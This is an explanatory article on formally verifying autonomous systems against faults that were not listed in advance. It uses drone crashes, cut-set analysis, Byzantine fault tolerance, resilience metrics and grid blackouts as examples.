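# Verifying resilience against unlisted faults: specified fault models and learned anomaly detection

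## What a safety proof assumes about faults

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers apply it to autonomous systems, such as cars, aircraft and robots that act without direct human control. The requirement usually concerns safety, for example that a car never hits anything. A proof covers only the circumstances that engineers wrote down beforehand, including the faults that may occur inside the machine. Nobody can complete that list for a large system, or for one that works outdoors among people. One suggested remedy is a program that learns how the system behaves when it works properly and raises an alarm when the behaviour departs from that pattern. However, such a program learns from a finite record of past runs, whereas a proof holds for every run that a model of the system allows.

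### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, using definitions set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, meaning a defect or disturbance that can make the system leave its intended behaviour. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise, and many faults stay dormant for long periods.

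Two drone crashes show a fault, an error and a failure in sequence. On 16 December 2024 an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped a package at the company's test range in Oregon and flew back to land. About 66 metres above the ground it cut the power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same from about 56 metres, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record of one of the crashes, which gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, followed by loss of engine power in flight. The defect in the update was the fault, the false altitude in the drone's computer was the error, and the loss of power in mid-air was the failure.

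The definition of a fault rightly includes the word "hypothesized", because the cause of a failure can remain in dispute even after an investigation. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, based on NTSB documents, said the update had made the drones' lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) more prone to false readings in rain. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The accounts of what set off the false readings disagree even though investigators had the wreckage and the flight data, which is more evidence than an engineer has when listing faults before the first flight.

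An error does not always cause a failure. The MK30's predecessor had two metal switches under its body that closed on contact with the ground, and its software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Under that rule, one wrong lidar reading could not stop the motors by itself. Amazon disputes that the old switches would have prevented the crashes and told Bloomberg that it had found other ways to replicate the switches.

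Resilience is the ability to keep or regain acceptable service after a fault or an unexpected change. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie complained that people in computing had long used the word as little more than a synonym for fault tolerance. He defined it as the persistence of dependability in the face of changes, which he sorted into foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseen. More recent usage still includes unforeseen changes. In the research seminar report *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola (2024) ask that a system keep providing its required functions despite both anticipated and unanticipated disturbances. One working group at the seminar borrowed its measures from control engineering: how long the service takes to settle after a disturbance, how far it overshoots, and how long it stays below an acceptable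 level.

Another group at the same seminar distinguished machines that are safe when they do nothing from those that are not. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a drone at 66 metres has to keep flying with reduced capability until it can land.

### Verification as a question about a model

A verification tool works on a mathematical model of the drone, not on the drone itself. The model describes the states the system can be in and how one state leads to another. A drone's state might consist of its altitude, speed, battery charge, latest sensor reading and whether its motors are running. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. The tool then reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool typically supplies a counterexample,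 a run of the model in which the property fails.

To define safety, engineers mark certain states as unsafe, meaning that the system must never enter them. Verification usually checks whether any state within a given initial set can evolve into a region marked in advance as "bad" (Chaterji, Naghizadeh et al., 2020, *Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers*). Reachability analysis does this by computing every state that the model can enter.

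In symbols, let $X_0$ be the set of starting states, $U$ the unsafe set, and $W$ the set of disturbances that the model allows, faults and weather alike. The model supplies a rule $f$ that turns a state $x$ and a disturbance $w$ into the next state, $f(x,w)$. At the start the reachable states are $R_0 = X_0$, and one more step gives

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x,w) : x \in R_t,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The model is safe if no $R_t$ has a state in common with $U$. Proving this gives a much stronger guarantee than any number of test flights, because the proof covers every starting state in $X_0$ and every sequence of disturbances from $W$.

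The proof's strength depends entirely on $W$, as a simplified version of the drone shows. Suppose the software stops the motors whenever the altitude reading falls below 10 centimetres, and the unsafe set contains every state in which the motors are off more than 50 centimetres above the ground. If $W$ includes reading errors of up to 5 centimetres, the motors can stop only when the true altitude is below 15 centimetres, so no run reaches the unsafe set and the proof succeeds. If only $W$ changes, to include reading errors of up to 66 metres, a drone at 66 metres can get a reading of zero and enter the unsafe set one step later.

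A verification's fault model is the explicit statement of which faults it takes into account. It can be a list of particular faults or, as in the toy drone, a limit on the size of a disturbance. Any fault outside the fault model is an unlisted fault, and the proof establishes nothing about unlisted faults. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

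If a fault model allows every conceivable fault, no design can pass verification. When all six of a drone's motors may stop at any moment, every possible design has a run that ends in a crash, and verification can no longer distinguish a good drone from a bad one. A milder form of this problem arises with models of the environment, which engineers often deliberately design to include more behaviour than can really occur. A proof of safety then still holds for the real system, but Seshia and colleagues argue that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, a model broad enough to be safe would probably produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Where disturbances are random, Chaterji and colleagues prefer to ask how likely the system is to stay safe instead of demanding a yes or no. This helps somewhat, but somebody must still decide which disturbances to include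 in the calculation.

### Unsafe states, environmental conditions and faults

So three things must be written down before the proof can start: the system's unsafe states, its operating conditions, and the faults it may suffer. Avizienis and colleagues expect a dependability specification to name the anticipated classes of faults and the environment of use, and they consider an omission in either to be a fault itself. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) treats the fault model as part of the context outside which a safety argument is of no use. The three lists go wrong in different ways, and those differences determine where learning might help.

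The unsafe states are often the easiest to write down. Seshia and colleagues think it should be "straightforward" to specify that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The requirement fits on one line, mentions no component of the car, and anyone can read it and object. Such requirements can still be wrong. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give a case from Singapore, where one driving handbook advises a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. An autonomous vehicle may be unable to obey both on a narrow road with a badly parked car, but people can find that kind of mistake by reading the rules side by side.

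Environmental conditions are harder to specify. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour its designers know, which is part of why proofs about operating systems have succeeded. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts this with robots, whose designers know the surroundings only partly at best. For a car in city traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can name all the relevant variables, let alone all their possible values. In October 2025, two MK30 drones struck the same crane in Arizona within a short time of each other. The first flight's planned altitude was about 60 metres, and the crane's boom can reach about 90 metres, according to its manufacturer. A proof would have to cover the crane in its description of the airspace, since a list of drone defects would not include it.

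"The drone does not hit anything and does not fall" is a nearly complete statement of Amazon's safety goal, but the events that have violated it, or threatened to, have little in common. Besides the crane and the software update, FLYING reports a collision between two drones while Amazon was testing flight with an engine out, an internet cable that a drone clipped on take-off in Texas, and desert dust that raised concerns about the altitude sensors. Some of these are faults in the drone and others are conditions around it, and an engineer trying to rule them all out in advance would have had to think of each one separately.

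A fault can also come from the way components interact. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with three sensible parts. A planner drew the path, a safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The researchers traced the behaviour to an unlucky choice of parameters for the planned paths. A list of the ways each part might break would not have included this fault.

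Leaving a possible fault out of a fault model is harder to notice than including an impossible one. An impossible fault may lead the tool to return a counterexample, which engineers can examine and dismiss. If they omit a fault that can occur, the tool reports that the system is safe, and that result looks the same as any other proof of safety.

### The roadmap's proposal, and learning what is normal

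Chaterji and colleagues' roadmap covers cyberphysical systems, such as power grids, farm machinery, medical devices and vehicles, in which software and physical equipment act on each other. They divide the work of making such systems resilient into what designers can build in beforehand and how the system responds when something goes wrong, and they concede that design alone "remains blind to future events". In their section on safety guarantees, they write that verification frameworks "require specification a priori of faults", which in many cases nobody can supply, either because the system is too large or because people cannot anticipate every "bad" configuration. Faster computers and better algorithms could ease the problem of size, but they wouldn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of. The wording also doesn't distinguish faults, which are causes, from bad configurations, which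 are outcomes. The drone example suggests that grouping them is too pessimistic about outcomes, because people can often say what a crash is without knowing what will cause one.

They offer their remedy in one cautious sentence, writing that the matter "may be ripe for integration with learning elements" as methods for assured autonomy advance. They do not say there what would be learned, name an algorithm, report an experiment, or explain what would happen to the proof if it included a learned component. Elsewhere in the roadmap they give a reason for caution: neural networks tend to make mistakes on rare inputs that testing did not cover. An unlisted fault may well produce such an input. They come closest to a concrete design when they discuss attacks on networks of cooperating machines. They suggest that trained neural networks can handle typical attacks of known kinds, while unsupervised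 learning, which needs no labelled examples, could pick out machines that behave abnormally. A person would then judge whether each case was an attack. They do not connect this idea to verification.

Anomaly detection means learning what is normal instead of listing what is wrong. Engineers record the system while it works properly, fit a statistical model to the recordings, and compute an anomaly score for each new observation, which is higher the further the observation departs from the learned pattern. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An altitude reading that drops instantly from 66 metres to zero while the propellers are still holding the drone up would stand out against any record of ordinary flights, whether or not anyone had listed faulty software updates as a possible fault. The idea is already in commercial use in some form. Amazon describes a separate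 computer on the MK30 that monitors the main flight-control program and can hand over to a backup controller if it detects an anomaly. Amazon had announced this design before the two drones fell in Oregon, so having a monitor does not guarantee that it will catch the anomaly that matters. Avizienis and colleagues note that any detecting mechanism can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by giving no signal when the service has failed. An unusual observation is also not necessarily a sign of danger. A detector trained only on flights in Oregon might give equally high scores to Arizona dust that was blinding a sensor and to harmless desert terrain.

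## Verification with a specified fault model

An anomaly detector adds something to a proof only if it catches faults that the proof leaves out. The fault model determines which faults those are. Engineers can list the ways each component may break, which gives precise results about those faults but none about others. Alternatively, they can assume a limit, such as "at most one of the four computers is faulty", and let the faulty computer do anything. This approach can cover faults that nobody has imagined, but it usually requires extra hardware or more cautious behaviour, and the assumed limit may be wrong.

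### Adding listed faults to a model

Engineers who work from a list of faults start with a model of the system in which every part works. The Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler developed xSAP, a tool that adds faults to such a model. As Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015) explain in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, an engineer supplies the fault-free model, a library of fault modes (ways a component can go wrong), and instructions that assign them to components. The library includes "stuck at" (the output freezes), "random" (the output takes arbitrary values) and "ramp down" (the output declines gradually), and engineers can add their own. They also choose whether a fault is permanent or comes and goes.

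From these inputs xSAP generates an extended model, in which each component can work correctly or behave according to one of its fault modes. Take an altitude sensor that may freeze. Let $h_t$ be the true altitude at step $t$, $y_t$ the sensor's reading, and $F_t$ a flag that equals 1 once the sensor has frozen. The fault-free model has only the rule $y_t = h_t$. The extended model has

$$y_t = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{if } F_t = 0 \\ y_{t-1} & \text{if } F_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

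and the flag may switch to 1 at any step.

A model checker, a program that explores all the runs of a model, then searches for a run that enters the unsafe set. If it finds one, the flags show which faults occurred during that run. Those faults form a cut set, a term Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015) use in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* for a group of component faults that may together make the whole system fail. A cut set is minimal if no smaller group within it is also a cut set. If a drone can crash whenever its battery fails, {battery} is a minimal cut set, but {battery, camera} is not, because the crash doesn't require the camera to fail.

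Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay describe a simple way to find all the minimal cut sets:

1. Search for any run that violates the safety requirement, and read off its faults.
2. Check whether the violation can still happen if at least one of those faults does not occur and no other component fails. If it can, continue with the smaller set.
3. Record the minimal set, exclude every run that contains all of its faults, and search again.
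4. Stop when no violating run is left. The list is then complete.

They tried their methods on a model of the Airbus A320's hydraulics with 11 component failures, which allow 2,048 combinations. In one run their tool found, an engine, two electric pumps and a unit that transfers power between circuits had all failed, and two of the three hydraulic circuits were off as a result. The aircraft was also flying slowly, and its emergency turbine was off although it had not failed, so the four failures may not have been enough by themselves. Bozzano (2017) makes the general point in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* that the faults in a cut set need not be sufficient, because a condition in the environment may have to coincide with them.

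Bozzano also describes algorithms that look for single faults first, then pairs, then larger combinations. If engineers have to stop the search early, they still have bounds on the full answer. This order suits aviation, where no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, because the search for cut sets of size one checks that requirement first.

The method can find mistakes that experts miss. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues from Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Boeing, reanalyses an aviation industry document that develops the brakes of an imaginary airliner through four successive designs. The document reports that the third design broke a rule that two operating modes must not be active together, and that the fourth design corrected this. The formal analysis showed that the flaw affected more of the designs than the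 document reports, and that engineers could have found it at the second design.

The same study also shows how simplifying a model can exclude a fault without anyone deciding to exclude it. To keep the analysis manageable, the team assumed that hydraulic fluid flows in only one direction, so they removed the valve that prevents backflow. They also gave the emergency pressure reserve an infinite supply. Both simplifications are reasonable for the questions they asked, but the fault model can no longer include a leak back through that valve or a reserve that runs out after repeated braking, however thoroughly it lists the fault modes of the remaining parts.

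### A worked example with two altitude sensors

Suppose a drone has two altitude sensors, a voter and a power supply that feeds all three. The voter combines the two readings and passes a single altitude to the flight computer. If only one reading arrives, it passes that one on. The unsafe set contains every state in which the drone is airborne and the computer receives no altitude. The engineers list one fault mode for each of the four components, in which the component stops producing output.

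The model checker starts with single faults. If the power supply fails, the sensors and the voter all stop, so {power} is a cut set. If the voter fails, the readings never reach the computer, so {voter} is another. If one sensor fails, the other still provides an altitude, and the drone stays safe. The only pair that includes neither the power supply nor the voter is the two sensors, and losing both leaves the computer without an altitude. Every larger combination contains one of these three sets. The minimal cut sets are therefore {power}, {voter} and {sensor 1, sensor 2}, and the checker has proved that the model has no others.

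Now suppose that on any given flight the power supply fails with probability $10^{-6}$, the voter with probability $10^{-6}$, and each sensor with probability $10^{-4}$. The probability of losing the altitude is

$$10^{-6} + 10^{-6} + (10^{-4})^2 = 2.01 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about two flights in a million. (The sum counts flights with two of these events twice, but they are too rare to matter.) Squaring the sensors' probability is correct only if the sensors fail independently of each other. Bittner and colleagues' tool makes this assumption for all faults except those that an engineer has grouped under a named common cause. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay assume independence too, and leave shared causes to a later analysis.

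But suppose that ice blocks both sensors together on one flight in 100,000, and that nobody listed icing. This is only a tenth as likely as the failure of one particular sensor. The true probability of losing the altitude is

$$2.01 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-5} = 1.201 \times 10^{-5},$$

about six times the computed figure. Every step of the proof was correct. The checker covered all sixteen combinations of the four faults and missed none of the minimal cut sets, and the arithmetic is right for the model it describes. If the engineers had thought of icing, they could have entered it as a common cause, just as Bittner and colleagues use the example of debris from a burst engine that damages several parts of an aircraft at once. The tool would then have reported {icing} as a fourth cut set.

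The omission also misleads anyone trying to make the drone safer. The power supply and the voter account for nearly all of the computed figure, so they look like the parts to improve, but making both perfect would remove only a sixth of the true risk. A third sensor of the same type would reduce the sensors' computed contribution from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$, but ice would block all three.

Listing the right component with the wrong fault mode can cause an even larger error. Suppose that a faulty sensor gives a plausible but wrong altitude instead of no altitude, and that the unsafe set also includes states in which the computer has no trustworthy altitude. When the two readings disagree, the voter cannot determine which is correct, so each sensor is now a cut set by itself. With the same hardware and probabilities, the total rises to $2.02 \times 10^{-4}$, about a hundred times the original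 figure.

### Formal fault injection

Fault injection is usually a test in which engineers corrupt a signal or disable a part, in the real system or a simulation, and watch what happens. Safety standards for industrial electronics and for cars recommend it. The test covers only the faults that engineers inject, at the moments they choose. If they freeze a drone's altitude sensor ten seconds after take-off and the drone lands safely, they still don't know what would have happened at eleven seconds.

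In *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) propose combining these tests with formal methods. A solver would search all the values and times that a fault description permits, instead of trying one fault at a time. xSAP does something similar with its extended models, but Farooqui and Sangchoolie want to use the approach throughout development and pass results between formal analysis and testing. The analysis could identify the most dangerous faults to test, and engineers could learn from the tests which faults to add to the formal model.

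Their early experiments show how hard this is. They simulated one car following another along 750 metres of road. The cars must reach the end without colliding or exceeding 36 metres per second. In one approach, they translated the cars' controllers into logical formulas so that a solver could look for faulty parameter values that would break these rules. In the other, they tried to learn a model of the faulty system with a program that interacted with the simulation. In both approaches, the number of possible states grew too large to handle (state-space explosion), and the learning program often never finished.

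Lengthening the list of faults helps only up to a point, because each new on-or-off fault doubles the number of combinations, and 40 faults allow about a trillion. Good algorithms avoid checking them one by one, but Farooqui and Sangchoolie observe that formal methods for analysing faults often work on only a small part of a system and typically cover a fixed set of faults. Engineers may therefore have to leave out faults they know about, as well as those they have never considered.

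### Arbitrary behaviour by a limited number of components

A broken component can send different information to different parts of a system. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how to handle this without describing the fault. They imagine generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. The generals represent computers, and the traitors represent faulty ones. A faulty computer may send anything, or nothing, to anyone, so the model covers worn-out hardware, programming mistakes and sabotage. The model restricts only the number of faults, assuming that at most $f$ of the $n$ computers are faulty.

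One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. When messages carry no signatures, a traitor can misreport what it received, and Lamport and colleagues prove that agreement then requires

$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

The case of three generals and one traitor shows why. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, the two lieutenants may have been sent different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations and so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat when the commander orders it. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal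 lieutenant attack and the other retreat. The result extends to larger groups. If $3f$ generals could cope with $f$ traitors, three generals could each play the part of a third of them and cope with one traitor, which the three-general case rules out.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, it can falsify only one of the three versions each loyal lieutenant has. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

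Under Lamport and colleagues' method, tolerating one faulty computer takes four computers and nine messages for each decision, and tolerating two takes seven computers and 156 messages. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the need for $3f+1$ computers to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, but a fault that let one computer forge another's signature would then lie outside the fault model. The unsigned method assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that the receiver knows who sent each one and can detect when one is missing.

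Four computers can also agree on a false altitude if they all rely on the same bad altimeter. And the limit on the number of faulty computers is hard to justify when they share a defect. Two MK30 drones cut their motors within four minutes of each other after a software update. Four computers running that software on a single drone would probably have made the same mistake, so the proof for $f = 1$ would not have applied.

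### Disturbances up to a known size

In a fault model, engineers can limit the size of a fault's effect instead of the number of components that fail. The toy drone stops its motors at readings below 10 centimetres and must not do so at altitudes above 50. Its proof allowed for reading errors of up to 5 centimetres. It is more useful to find the largest error for which the proof still holds, which is 40 centimetres, because a reading below 10 then still means a true altitude below 50.

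In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) define resilience as the largest disturbance under which a system still meets its requirements. They write the requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For some kinds of requirement on linear systems, whose equations contain no products or powers of the variables, they compute this value exactly. Their examples are the temperature of a building, a car's adaptive cruise control and an electric motor. For systems that change continuously in time, *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) computes a lower bound, so the true value is at least as large as the computed one. That paper contrasts this kind of resilience with fault tolerance, which concentrates on detecting particular failures and recovering from them.

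A limit on error size covers any fault whose effect stays within it. Dust, rain and a software defect can all cause altimeter errors, and the proof for the toy drone covers all three as long as the combined error stays below 40 centimetres. The proof doesn't cover an altimeter that reads zero at 66 metres, whatever the reason.

Engineers can also design the controller to tolerate as much disturbance as possible, as Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) do in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*. Suppose the toy drone's motors must also stop reliably once it has landed. With a threshold of $c$ centimetres, the drone avoids stopping too early if the error is at most $50 - c$, and it is sure to stop on the ground if the error is less than $c$. The original threshold of 10 therefore tolerates only errors below 10 centimetres, while the best threshold, $c = 25$, tolerates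 errors below 25. But with the higher threshold, even a drone with a perfect sensor drops the last 25 centimetres of every landing instead of the last 10. More generally, a controller that must withstand the worst disturbance in its set performs worse in ordinary operation.

For nonlinear systems, Ait Si and colleagues use scenario optimisation, which replaces the full range of possibilities with a random sample. This gives a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof that covers every disturbance in the set.

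### Loss of control over an actuator

A limit on a fault's size is of little use when the fault can push as hard as the system's own controls. After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters on the station had to push back until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) models such events as the loss of an actuator, a device such as a thruster, motor or wing flap. The lost actuator stops obeying commands and may produce any output within its normal range. The model also assumes that a sensor on each actuator measures its output, so the controller can respond at once.

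The system then follows the equation

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Cw,$$

where $x$ is the state, $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, $u$ contains the outputs that the controller still commands, and $w$ contains the runaway outputs. Bouvier and Ornik ask whether the controller can reach its target for every possible $w$. Let $P$ be the set of pushes that the working actuators can produce together and $Q$ the set of pushes that the runaway actuator can produce. What remains for steering is

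$$Z = \{\, z \in P : z - q \in P \text{ for every } q \in Q \,\}.$$

$Z$ contains the pushes the controller can still deliver after cancelling whatever the runaway actuator does. If $Z$ includes some push in every direction, the controller can always bring the system back to rest, provided small deviations don't grow exponentially by themselves.

Bouvier and Ornik applied the theory to a model of a fighter jet. The other actuators could cancel a runaway in any one actuator except thrust vectoring, which steers by tilting the engine's exhaust and affects pitch or yaw more than all the others combined. Even without a thrust vectoring fault, Bouvier and Ornik could not guarantee that the jet would recover from every state, because the jet is unstable on its own and the linear model is accurate only near one flight condition.

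A system that passes the test may still be much slower after the fault, perhaps too slow for a drone that needs to avoid an obstacle. In a model of three offices, a worker keeps opening and closing a door and window while the building's controller tries to cool the rooms. From one starting point, cooling takes 110.5 seconds in the worst case instead of 42.5, and from any starting point it takes at most six times as long as normal. If the worker takes over the central heating and cooling unit instead, it takes at most ten times as long.

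Resilience also requires a lot of extra hardware. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) shows that an $n$-dimensional linear system that moves only when its actuators drive it needs at least $2n + 1$ actuators to survive losing control of any one. For example, if a cart on a straight track has two equally strong thrusters and one runs away, the other can cancel it but has no thrust left to move the cart, so a third is needed. In three dimensions the minimum is seven actuators, and thirteen are enough to survive losing control of any two.

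This is still less restrictive than treating the runaway as an unknown disturbance. Robust control, the standard method for unknown disturbances, works only if they are much smaller than the system's own controls. Measuring the faulty actuator removes that restriction but makes the proof depend on the sensor. The fault model assumes that $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay the same, whereas damage that jams a wing flap may change how the whole aircraft flies. The theory also relies on linear equations, although *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) extends the idea approximately to nonlinear ones.

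### Recovery within a deadline

All of these methods try to keep a system within its requirements, but some requirements allow brief violations. A self-driving car should stay in its lane, but it may have to leave briefly when another vehicle crowds it. A usual safety requirement treats this as a failure. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the car to return to its lane within a deadline and stay there for some minimum time.

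They write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Let $\varphi$ be the original requirement, $\alpha$ the deadline for recovery, and $\beta$ the minimum period of correct service afterwards. The resilience requirement is

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \;=\; \neg\varphi \ \text{ until}_{[0,\alpha]} \ \text{always}_{[0,\beta)}\ \varphi.$$

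$\varphi$ may be false for at most $\alpha$ and must then stay true for at least $\beta$. Only the first recovery counts. If a car returns to its lane for half a second, drifts out again and then returns permanently before the deadline, it doesn't meet the requirement.

Chen and colleagues also score how well a system does. If recovery takes a time $t_{\text{rec}}$ and correct service then lasts for $t_{\text{dur}}$, the score is the pair

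$$(\alpha - t_{\text{rec}},\; t_{\text{dur}} - \beta),$$

and both numbers should be positive. They keep the two separate because a fast recovery that soon fails and a slow one that lasts are hard to rank against each other. In one test, a simulated delivery drone had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 4 seconds. Its load made it spiral as it climbed, so it repeatedly came too close. In its slowest recovery it took 4.25 seconds to regain its distance and then kept it for 9.8, which gives a score of $(-0.25, 5.8)$. It missed the deadline by a quarter of a second, but the recovery lasted.

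The formula mentions no fault and measures recovery time from the violation, whatever the cause. It is therefore a good way to specify resilience against unlisted faults, but it is a requirement, not a fault model. Chen and colleagues scored individual simulated runs, but to prove that a drone always recovers in time, an engineer must also state which disturbances it may face, using a list or one of the limits above. The same is true of controllers designed to meet such requirements, as in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022).

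A recovery deadline allows the system to violate its requirement until the deadline passes, so the deadline has to be shorter than the time in which a violation does lasting harm. Four seconds may be acceptable for a drone that has drifted too close to a wall, but it would be too long for a drone that has lost power at 66 metres, which hits the ground after about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance.

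## Why fault lists stay incomplete

Engineers may leave a fault off a list because there are too many combinations to check, or because nobody thought of it. They have good methods for the first problem, although those methods rest on their own assumptions. The second problem is harder, but the missing fault isn't always a complete surprise. Before two recent incidents, one on the Spanish electricity grid and one among AI agents, people had some warning of the danger, but the safeguards still didn't cover it.

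### The number of combinations

Suppose a system has $n$ components, each of which can fail in $m$ ways. A combination of $k$ faults consists of $k$ components and one fault mode for each, so the number of combinations is

$$\binom{n}{k}\, m^k.$$

With 1,000 components and three fault modes each, there are 3,000 single faults, about 4.5 million pairs and about 4.5 billion triples. If a computer takes a millisecond to check each combination, it needs 75 minutes for the pairs, 52 days for the triples and 106 years for the groups of four. These counts exclude timing. If each fault can begin at any of 100 moments, there are a million cases for every triple.

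Good tools check many combinations of faults at once. A symbolic method describes a large set of them with a single logical formula. For example, "the power supply has failed" covers every combination that includes that failure, so a tool that proves the formula leads to a crash has proved that all of those combinations do. Engineers can also set a cut-off order, the largest number of simultaneous faults they will consider, on the grounds that larger combinations are too improbable to matter.

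But a cut-off can leave out more risk than it seems to. If each of the 1,000 components fails independently with probability $10^{-4}$ on a given flight, any particular three fail together with probability $10^{-12}$. There are about 166 million groups of three, though, so the chance that at least three components fail on the same flight is about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is higher than the chance that any particular component fails. Stopping at pairs is safe only if most triples are harmless, and the engineers haven't checked the triples. If one failure makes the next more likely, large combinations can be far more common than this calculation suggests.

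Engineers may also have to simplify the model to make a large search possible. A study in *Joule* examined billions of events that might trigger blackouts in Europe, using simplified power-flow equations. In SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026), Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, points out that these equations cannot represent unstable voltages. Unstable voltages blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and a search of that model would miss such an event no matter how many triggers it included.

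### Failures without an unlisted broken part

In 2023 a faulty protection relay in Brazil disconnected a single 500-kilovolt power line. Other lines disconnected in a cascade, and about 30 million people lost power. Any list of single faults would include the loss of a line. But according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the operator's models did not accurately represent how solar and wind plants behave, so it did not know it was running the grid at risk. The operator could have had a complete list of single faults and still missed the danger, because its models predicted the wrong consequences for this one.

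Other failures involve no broken part. For example, the self-driving car could get stuck at an intersection because its steering limit and its emergency braking reinforced each other. Learned components can also fail this way. A neural network can misread a snow-covered stop sign even though its weights are unchanged since training. Fault modes such as "stuck at" don't describe this kind of mistake. Engineers could let the network's output take any value, but then a car that relies on the network to find stop signs would fail verification.

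Engineers can try to verify the neural network itself. Chaterji and colleagues explain that the tools available in 2020 checked small regions around a limited set of test inputs, for example by proving that no slight change to the pixels of a test image alters the network's output. To extend that result to new images, engineers must assume that those images come from the same distribution as the test images. An image of a snowy road would violate that assumption if all the test images showed summer.

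An open environment also contains equipment that the operator doesn't control. In February 2025 a fault on Sri Lanka's grid made the voltage sag, and a protective function in many small solar installations switched them off. The whole country of 22 million people lost power. According to EPRI, the grid's owner then went door to door collecting records from thousands of devices to find out why they had disconnected. The owner would have needed the same information beforehand to include this behaviour in a fault model.

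### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid failed across all of mainland Spain and Portugal, cutting power to about 60 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by overvoltage (voltage that is too high).

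Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants generally absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, as the rules required, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less, even if the voltage was already high. If a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further for nearby plants.

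*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses the panel's data to trace how this happened. In less than a minute after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorbed roughly 100 megavars less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a group of plants near Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption. ENTSO-E lists two more large losses, of 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. At 12:33:21 the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and the grid blacked out seconds later.

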